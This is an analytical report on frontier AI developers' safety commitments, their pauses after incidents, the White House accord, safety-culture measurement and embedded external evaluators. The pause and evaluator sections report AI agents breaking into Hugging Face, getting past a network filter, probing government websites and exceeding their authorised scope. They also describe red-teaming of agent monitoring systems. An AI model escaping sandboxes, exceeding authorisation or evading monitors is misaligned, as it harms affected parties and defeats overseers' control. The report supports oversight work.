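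Anthropic has clearly relaxed its commitments when they became difficult to meet. Before the February rewrite, it had already done so twice. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that deadlines were producing rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to stop, and it activated that level the same month. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. Both explanations are reasonable, but a company under pressure would also have made these changes.

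A third case is more ambiguous. According to its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February 2026 that its latest model could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this capability threshold, along with the duty to make a full safety case for any model that crossed it. But Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though it maintained that the model was below the threshold.

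The best example at OpenAI is a clause it added in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause weakens OpenAI's written commitment, but its conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to follow competitors.

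The case against Google DeepMind is weaker because it is mostly about a late safety document, which is much less serious than dropping a pledge to pause. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety document until weeks later. About 60 British parliamentarians called this a breach of promises Google had made at an international summit in Seoul, while the company said it was keeping them.

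ARI is therefore right that all three have shown some flexibility, but the cases differ too much to treat as one pattern. Anthropic may also look worst partly because it records every change and publishes its own lapses. Developers that make vaguer promises also have fewer specific commitments to weaken.

### When managers did stop work

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

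The breach of Hugging Face in July was the obvious prompt for the pause, but OpenAI's own policy also gave it reason to be cautious. On 7 August the company had said that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, the level at which its framework required safeguards during development. Because OpenAI had both reasons, the pause is weak evidence of what either the policy or the breach would have achieved alone.

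In September, OpenAI announced that it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. News agencies attributed the pause to different incidents. Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date and kept the decision to resume training for itself, saying it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

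OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger evidence of commitment. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Managers gave up a product launch because of a test result, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. But the 2025 framework tracked only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. An agent that exceeds its instructions doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories, so the managers may have gone beyond what their written policy required.

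They were also under heavy outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company, and another escape so soon after the last could have harmed it far more than a late product. A delay that protects a company from worse trouble is still good for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what managers would do if nobody were watching.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt to evaluations was probably a response to the break-ins that had occurred during them. Its problems with training environments began earlier, and it had already frozen changes to them in April, months before the break-ins came to light. The April freeze is one of the better examples of managers making a sacrifice before any public embarrassment.

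Anthropic's policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither seems to have applied. This partly supports Karnofsky, since the company stopped risky work in the same year it gave up its pledge to pause. But these stoppages lasted weeks and covered only part of the company's work. The old pledge had become unacceptable because it could have led to a pause lasting years.

Some release delays resulted from government action rather than management's choice. According to ARI, Trump administration restrictions prevented Anthropic from freely releasing its Mythos-class models in June, and the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a while. These delays should not count as signs of management's commitment.

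Existing frameworks mostly base their triggers on a model's capabilities, but several of the 2026 stoppages followed a model's actions, such as leaving a test environment. A framework would have covered more of that year's incidents if it had also required managers to stop work after an escape. Outsiders can also verify an escape more easily than a capability.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The single page of text asks for four layers of control:

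- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry. It also ensures that models don't break into technical systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls function as intended.
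- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company corrects the faults they find.

This is close to the division of responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the Code but has accepted a similar structure in Washington. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those at the meeting.

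Of the tests of a credible commitment, the accord does best on establishing who is responsible, because a board committee that receives an auditor's warning can't later claim ignorance. The accord expects companies to fix problems but sets no level of danger at which they must stop training or withhold a model. The auditor checks whether controls work as the company intended, so a company could pass with controls designed to do little.

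The accord also has no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text only raises the possibility that its measures will become law. It could still matter in court, where a signatory without a working board committee would have to explain why it neglected a precaution its own executive had endorsed.

Whether an outsider could detect a breach depends on the auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might therefore audit controls it helped a developer design. Desai's company sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but her point is correct. Illinois's audit law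 is at least explicit about conflicts of interest.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. On 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing, Desai still described clearer expectations for auditors as an opportunity for them. By early December there appeared to be no public list of the auditors they had hired or the directors on their committees. Outsiders can't check even the simplest parts of the accord without that information.

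An earlier voluntary agreement was easier to check because, unlike the accord, it had a deadline. At and after the Seoul summit of May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, due by February 2025. METR counted twelve that had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, even though publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

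## Can an outsider measure a developer's safety culture?

A measure of safety culture has to capture things like whether the directors on a developer's safety committee welcome bad news, which a list of their names would not show. The nuclear industry has been trying to measure safety culture for decades, and its staff surveys give weak but real information about how well a plant runs. The best-documented rating of AI developers instead measures what companies write about themselves.

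### Four kinds of evidence

A full assessment of a nuclear plant's safety culture combines surveys, interviews, observation and document review, because each method misses things that another can catch.

- A survey reaches hundreds of people, who can answer anonymously, and it lets assessors compare departments or years. It rarely explains why people answered as they did, and it misses problems that they have stopped noticing.
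- Interviews supply reasons and examples. They reach far fewer people, though, and those people may worry about who will see the notes.
- Observers who sit in on shift handovers and planning meetings can catch habits that nobody would think to mention. But people behave better when someone is watching, and the decision that matters most may not come up that week.
- Documents such as repair backlogs and meeting minutes record what people did before they knew that an assessor would look. They leave out whatever nobody wrote down.

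At Davis-Besse, an assessor would have learned more from the photographs of rust on the reactor lid than from a survey of staff who had got used to seeing it.

Suppose assessors want to know whether engineers at an AI developer can stop a dangerous test. In an anonymous survey, 85% of the engineers agree that they could. In interviews, nobody can remember anyone doing it. According to company records, engineers asked to stop four tests last year, and managers let all four continue. At a planning meeting, an engineer begins to describe a problem, and a manager asks whether it can wait until after the launch. The company would have scored well on the survey alone. The contradiction between the survey and the records is more informative than either source alone.

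### What a survey can predict

The best test of such surveys comes from American nuclear plants. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a summer 2010 survey that asked randomly chosen staff and contractors to rate 110 statements on a seven-point scale. One was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". About half of the 6,333 people invited replied, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the industry. The researchers kept 60 of the statements, averaged the answers at each site and compared these averages with eleven measures of performance, in the same year and the next. The table gives eight of the measures. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

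| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints taken to the regulator | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings tagged with a cultural cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Intensity of the regulator's oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
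| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

Most of these correlations are around −0.3. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.3 means that a plant in the lower half for culture has about a 60% chance of being in the worse half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A regulator could reasonably use such a survey to decide which plant to inspect first, but the correlation is much too weak to justify a penalty.

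Morrow and colleagues thought the relationships were more consistent within the same year. But for the overall survey score, the average across all eleven measures was about the same in both years, at −0.26 and −0.27. This suggests that the survey measured something lasting, not just the mood after a bad few months. The weak result for workplace accidents fits the Baker Panel's warning that injury rates are a poor measure of the danger of a major release.

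Reactor shutdowns and water chemistry are better evidence than the inspection findings, because they depend much less on anyone's opinion. Inspectors decide which findings to tag with a cultural cause, and they may already know a plant's reputation, so the correlation with those findings could partly reflect two groups of people sharing an opinion. The outcomes include no serious accidents, because there were none to count, and a single survey can't show that poor culture caused the problems. Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established a score below which a culture is unhealthy.

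The study also shows how many people an assessor needs to ask. Its *F* statistic, which compares the variation between sites with the variation among people at the same site, was 3.71, with an average of 46 respondents per site. The share of all variation that lies between sites is then roughly (*F* − 1)/(*F* + 46 − 1), or 6%, so knowing where someone worked told you very little about how they would answer.

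Averaging the answers of 46 people per site removes much of this noise, and about 73% of the variation in the sites' averages reflected real differences between sites. With six people per site, that share would fall to about 26%. An outsider who talks to half a dozen engineers at an AI developer may learn a lot about particular events, but shouldn't use the engineers' general impressions to rank the company against its competitors.

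### Accidents change what people say

Studies in other industries have found correlations of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues report the average correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries from two meta-analyses. It was −0.39 across six studies in *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) and −0.24 across 11 studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010). Both figures are corrected for imprecise measurement, so the raw correlations would be somewhat weaker.

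Many studies surveyed workers about safety climate and then compared the answers with injuries from the previous months or years. Researchers usually interpret a link between the two as evidence that a good climate prevents injuries by leading people to work safely, but these injuries happened before the survey. Beus and colleagues argued that the studies had instead tested the effect of injuries on climate. When a colleague gets hurt, people take it as a sign of how much the company cares about safety, and they rate the company lower in the next survey.

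They therefore separated the studies by timing. Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. But a 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found that safety climate correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.33) than with past ones (−0.22). Clarke had mixed individuals' opinions with the shared opinions of groups, though, which makes her comparison harder to interpret. Probably injuries affect safety climate and climate also affects injuries, and a correlation that ignores timing combines the two effects.

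This would matter a lot at an AI developer. Suppose someone had surveyed OpenAI's staff in early June 2026 and again that September. The second survey would probably have given worse results, because everyone had since learned that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Yet by then OpenAI had paused some training and tightened its monitoring. An outsider comparing the surveys could conclude that its culture had deteriorated just as it was improving. A developer that had been lucky, or hadn't looked for incidents, would get flattering answers. Surveying staff at fixed dates and comparing the results only with later events would reduce this problem.

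Beus and colleagues also found that badly chosen questions exaggerate the link between safety climate and injuries. Some surveys include questions about how dangerous the job is, which measure the hazard rather than the company's attitude to it. At an AI developer, the team that tests whether models can help make biological weapons should say that its work is dangerous, but that answer would not be a criticism of its managers.

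Questions about management seem to be the most useful. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries in the meta-analysis. In the nuclear survey, answers to the 20 questions on that subject correlated 0.98 with the overall score, though they made up a third of it. Questions about people's own sense of responsibility for safety were nearly useless, because almost everyone gave themselves top marks and the answers were barely related to how the plant performed.

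### Rating what developers publish

Outsiders usually can't survey an AI developer's staff, so they rate its documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI developers manage risk. They drew up 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework against each one. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

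The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Culture makes up 10% of governance, so it is worth 2.5% of the total. It is scored on three equally weighted criteria: a strong "tone from the top", meaning that leadership clearly commits to managing risk; a strong risk culture, including training and safety drills; and a culture of speaking up, with clear procedures for whistleblowers.

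| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture score | Governance score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
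| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 7% | 8% |

For example, the framework of Magic, a start-up that works on AI for programming, got 25% for tone from the top, 10% for risk culture and 0% for speaking up, an average of about 12%. Culture counts for 2.5% of the total score, so it contributed 0.3 of a percentage point to Magic's total of 11%. Full marks for culture would have raised that total by only about two points.

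The zero means that Magic's framework contains no relevant whistleblowing procedure or commitment, not that its engineers are afraid to speak. Magic would get the same score whether its engineers could take a worry straight to the chief executive, as may be possible in a small company, or knew that doing so would end their careers. Google DeepMind also got 12% for culture, but with different marks for tone and risk culture, so frameworks with different contents can get the same overall score.

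xAI's result is the best reason not to treat these figures as measurements of culture. Its 58% was the second-highest culture score, nearly three times OpenAI's. The raters gave it credit for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" and for protecting whistleblowers. They also counted a statement that xAI might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which isn't the same as asking whether they feel safe reporting a problem. Yet Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite having promised to share such results.

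The researchers warn that a company may do more than it publishes, or publish commitments that it doesn't keep, and that nobody outside can tell which without an independent audit. Their marks also mostly reflect whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for hiring an auditor who lacked the necessary expertise.

They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. This did not necessarily bias the marks, but an organisation that helps write a framework will tend to include what scores well on its own criteria. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

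The rating is more useful as a check on whether companies have made specific promises. For example, only Anthropic had a clearly defined executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. So most companies have chosen not to make much better governance commitments, even though companies already know how to write them.

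Other ratings cover more than frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, uses 33 indicators in six areas. Its winter 2025 edition rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas the SaferAI team put Meta one point ahead overall and three points ahead on governance. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Broader ratings also count things like published safety research, and Meta's more explicit framework doesn't make up for its shortfall there. Published research is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how managers respond when an engineer asks them to delay a launch.

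### Surveying a handful of companies

Outsiders could come closer to measuring a developer's safety culture if all developers used the same staff survey. The EU's Code of Practice lists anonymous surveys among its examples of a healthy risk culture, but it has no standard questionnaire, so developers' results may not be comparable. The nuclear survey would be a good starting point if questions about evaluations and releases replaced those about reactors.

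It would be hard to show that the survey predicted anything. With 63 sites, researchers could detect a correlation of about −0.25. With eight frontier developers, a correlation would have to be stronger than −0.7 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 85 organisations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3, and there may never be that many frontier developers. The link could be stronger in AI than in nuclear power, because American nuclear plants work under one strict regulator and are probably more alike. But it would have to be more than twice as strong for a study of eight companies to detect it.

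Researchers could get around this by comparing teams within companies. If teams whose members doubted their managers' commitment later skipped more safety reviews, that would be some evidence that the survey works. Developers would have to share records of each team's conduct, and the comparison would reveal little about chief executives, since every team in a company has the same one. A regulator could use even an unvalidated survey to decide where to start asking questions. If 80% of one developer's product staff trusted its reporting channel but only 30% of its security staff did, the regulator could see that something was wrong without knowing whether survey answers predict conduct.

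### When a bad score has consequences

Morrow and colleagues used the nuclear survey for research and mention no penalty for a plant that scored badly, so their correlations come from people who had little reason to lie. If a regulator used the same questions to decide whether an AI developer could release a model, managers would have a strong reason to influence the answers. Without threatening anyone, they could remind staff before the survey how much the company had spent on safety, or mention that a poor result would delay the launch. Many employees also own shares, so they might give generous answers unprompted.

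Ratings of documents are even easier to influence, because a company can improve its score by hiring a good writer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company worried about SB 53's penalties for broken promises could still earn marks for tone by writing at length about its values, because no court can enforce those statements.

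Counting incidents has the opposite problem, because the easiest way to improve the figures is to stop reporting. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons that include fear of discipline and of losing rewards. AI incidents may be even easier to leave out of the count, because they can go unnoticed in a way that an injury doesn't, and an engineer who does notice an AI agent trying a password it shouldn't have can close the log without telling anyone.

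A rise in reported near misses may mean that more are happening or that staff are reporting a larger share of them. Suppose a developer had 40 near misses last year and its staff reported 10 of them. This year it had 30 and staff reported 18. Reports have risen by 80% although near misses have fallen by a quarter. A regulator who sees only the reports can't distinguish this company from one whose tests are getting out of control.

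Where people report problems can help explain the number of reports. Nuclear workers can take complaints, which the NRC calls allegations, directly to the regulator. In 2010 the number per site ranged from 1 to 66. Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude, meaning a readiness to notice and report problems, tended to have more allegations that year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers go to the NRC when they lose confidence in their own company's procedures. So a fall in internal reports should worry the regulator if complaints to it are rising. If both are falling, the company may be getting safer, or its staff may have given up on reporting.

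An outsider with access to test logs could do better by estimating how much goes unreported. Suppose an assessor reads a random sample of this year's logs from the developer above and finds 20 near misses, 12 of which staff had reported. That implies a reporting rate of 60%, so the year's 18 reports represent about 30 near misses. If staff had reported only 5 of 20 near misses in a similar sample from last year, the rate was 25% and that year's 10 reports represent about 40. The assessor can now see that the developer has improved. But the method only works for near misses that leave a trace in the logs, so it wouldn't find a case where a manager was about to approve an untested model and changed her mind after a colleague phoned.

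## What can independent monitors see, and who controls their access?

In the United States, AI developers still decide which outsiders can read their test logs, at least until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Under the terms they then agreed, evaluators at Anthropic can investigate how the company handles risk, while those at OpenAI mostly investigate its models.

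### Testing a model, auditing a company, staying inside

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers has consisted of testing one model, usually before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5 they covered deception, hacking and whether the model could plan laboratory work, among other things. A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the specific settings of the test. Outside evaluators also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

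Even a perfect test of a model would reveal little about the company that built it. Someone testing OpenAI's models in June 2026 might have found that they could break out of a sandbox, but not that news of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response.

An audit of the company could have found that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to one. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated. But METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved. An audit also describes a company at one time, so an auditor who left OpenAI in April would have missed every warning that preceded the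 Hugging Face breach.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems or models. Their main attraction is that they stay long enough to compare how managers respond to an alert in a quiet week with how they respond to a similar one just before a launch. The main danger is that they will get used to what they see. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, rust built up for years even though government inspectors worked there.

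Someone can work in a developer's offices without being a continuing monitor. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises were very useful, but each was a temporary inspection of one safeguard.

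### Four levels of assurance

Readers who learn that outsiders have "independently assessed" a developer can't tell what the assessment involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. That confidence depends on what the auditors could see and how much they had to take on trust.

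| Level | What the audit involves | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems | The claims about those systems hold up, provided the company's information was accurate and complete | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The findings cover the company as well as its systems, but it could still have deceived the auditors | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
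| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust and cover the company's systems, processes and risks more fully | The findings deserve more confidence than at AAL-2, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough evidence of their own to detect any important deception | The company has not misled the auditors about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

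Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations because testing parts separately can lead to what they call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor treats a part as if it were the whole. For instance, an auditor might test a model's safeguards and conclude that the company is safe, when the company might also run a copy of the model internally without them, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests. A model that never reaches a customer can still do harm, so their audits would cover internal use, along with information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors would read governance records, interview staff and check how the company divides its computing power.

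They classify safety culture as one of the slower-moving parts of a company, which auditors should examine in depth from time to time. Software would monitor the parts that change quickly, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. This is mostly sensible, but a culture's habits may change quickly in a fast-growing company. In the invented case of the open network connection, team leaders rarely waived security review in the spring but nearly always waived it by autumn. An annual audit in March would have found nothing wrong, and no serious incident would have triggered an extra review in time. Auditors could reduce this risk by having software track a few signs of culture between visits, such as how often managers waive a review.

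The proposal's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers and would probably get more work if it succeeded. That is a reason to check their argument, though not to reject it. They also admit that nobody, including assessors like them, can yet rule out deception by a developer.

### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. He thought they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company too.

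On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a letter setting out the minimum conditions evaluators would need. More than 200 researchers signed it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

Negotiations over the details were harder. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take them to a rival. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

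On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks.

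METR is the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, is in that tier. Requiring approval might be tolerable for a first engagement, but it means a new evaluator has to please Anthropic before it is free to criticise the company.

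OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
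- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic, by contrast, says embedded evaluators should be able to verify that it keeps its commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. For safety culture, this is the most important difference between the two programmes. An evaluator at OpenAI may learn a great deal about how a model behaved during training, but none is assigned to find out who decided to let a dangerous test continue.

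### The terms compared

OpenAI's terms vary between the four organisations. The table gives those for Apollo, which has published the most detail, and Anthropic's terms for METR.

| Subject | Evaluators' minimum conditions | OpenAI and Apollo | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | Broad access to the company | Only staff OpenAI has approved, unless it agrees to more; formal conversations go on record | Staff encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues |
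| Internal messages | Broad access to the company | No access to Slack, the staff messaging system | Internal systems roughly as for the risk assessment teams; messages not specifically mentioned |
| Scope | Broad access to the company | Four agreed claims, about particular models and periods | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Right to publish | Independent control of findings | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
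| Payment | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Termination | Protection from retaliation | No grounds reported | No grounds reported |

The restriction on interviews could do more damage than it seems. Suppose 10 of a company's 300 employees know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews 30 employees chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company chooses the 30, the chance could be zero, even if nobody means to hide anything, because managers will naturally pick the people who know most about the agreed topic. Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it first has to find out which employees to suggest.

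If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer therefore couldn't criticise a manager to them without the company knowing. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over how they had handled sensitive information, which may make its engineers still more cautious. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews.

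Apollo also can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours. But much of the evidence about a safety culture consists of what people say about their managers, and OpenAI's managers are unlikely to confirm that they pressed an engineer to drop a concern. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

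Anthropic's terms have gaps too. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic excludes architecture because of the risk of leaks. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, but it can also affect how easy a model's reasoning is to follow. METR might notice from the outputs that a new model was harder to monitor, but without seeing the design it would struggle to judge whether Anthropic could have avoided the problem.

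In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI answered its critics by saying that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. A gradual start is reasonable when outsiders will be handling valuable secrets. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, since the evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had agreed to much broader terms with METR in October. It also doesn't explain why Altman had promised employee-like access.

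### The dispute at OpenAI

The limits of the programme led to a public argument within three weeks. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of a model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, identifies that part as reinforcement learning.

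Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where OpenAI limits access.

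One of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions. Apollo could refute this with one example from a single stage of training, but to support it, Apollo would have to examine every stage in which the model could have acquired such an incentive. If Apollo sees only reinforcement learning and finds nothing, it can conclude only that this stage appears clean. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

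Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, so a careful reader of its report would not be misled. But OpenAI could still truthfully say that six independent researchers had spent four months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues' levels would help because OpenAI would also have to state what level of assurance those four months had provided.

Political pressure also partly explains the programme's timing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, whose signatories had agreed to outside assessment. In the same week, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, and alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested these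 allegations yet. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask the court to make OpenAI hand over the internal messages that its assessors aren't allowed to read.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that loses its access can't easily do its work elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without any one developer's money, but it can't read a developer's logs without that developer's permission.

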